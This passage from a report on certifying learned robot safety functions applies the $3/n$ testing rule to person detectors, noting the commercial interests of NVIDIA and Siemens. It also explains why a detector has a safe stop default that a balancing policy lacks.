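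Testing could in principle supply the missing figure. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a person detector meets the failure rate for level d would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need 125 days for level d and nearly three and a half years for level e. Somebody would also have to notice every missed person, including those who came to no harm. A large fleet might therefore justify level d, but a new product could not do so by testing alone. There is also no proof that covers every possible camera image, as explained in the section on learned monitors.

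Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. NVIDIA sells the platform and leads the group writing TS 22440, and Siemens makes conventional safety controllers. In their published arguments, NVIDIA and Agility give no measured hourly failure rate for a learned safety function.

Certification is easier to justify for detecting people than for keeping balance. Engineers can set a detector to request a stop whenever its confidence is low, so many of its errors only delay the robot. A balancing policy has no equally simple safe default, because the robot falls if the policy does nothing. Even a certified detector would therefore depend on an uncertified policy to carry out the stop, unless the robot had a separate balance controller that engineers could certify.
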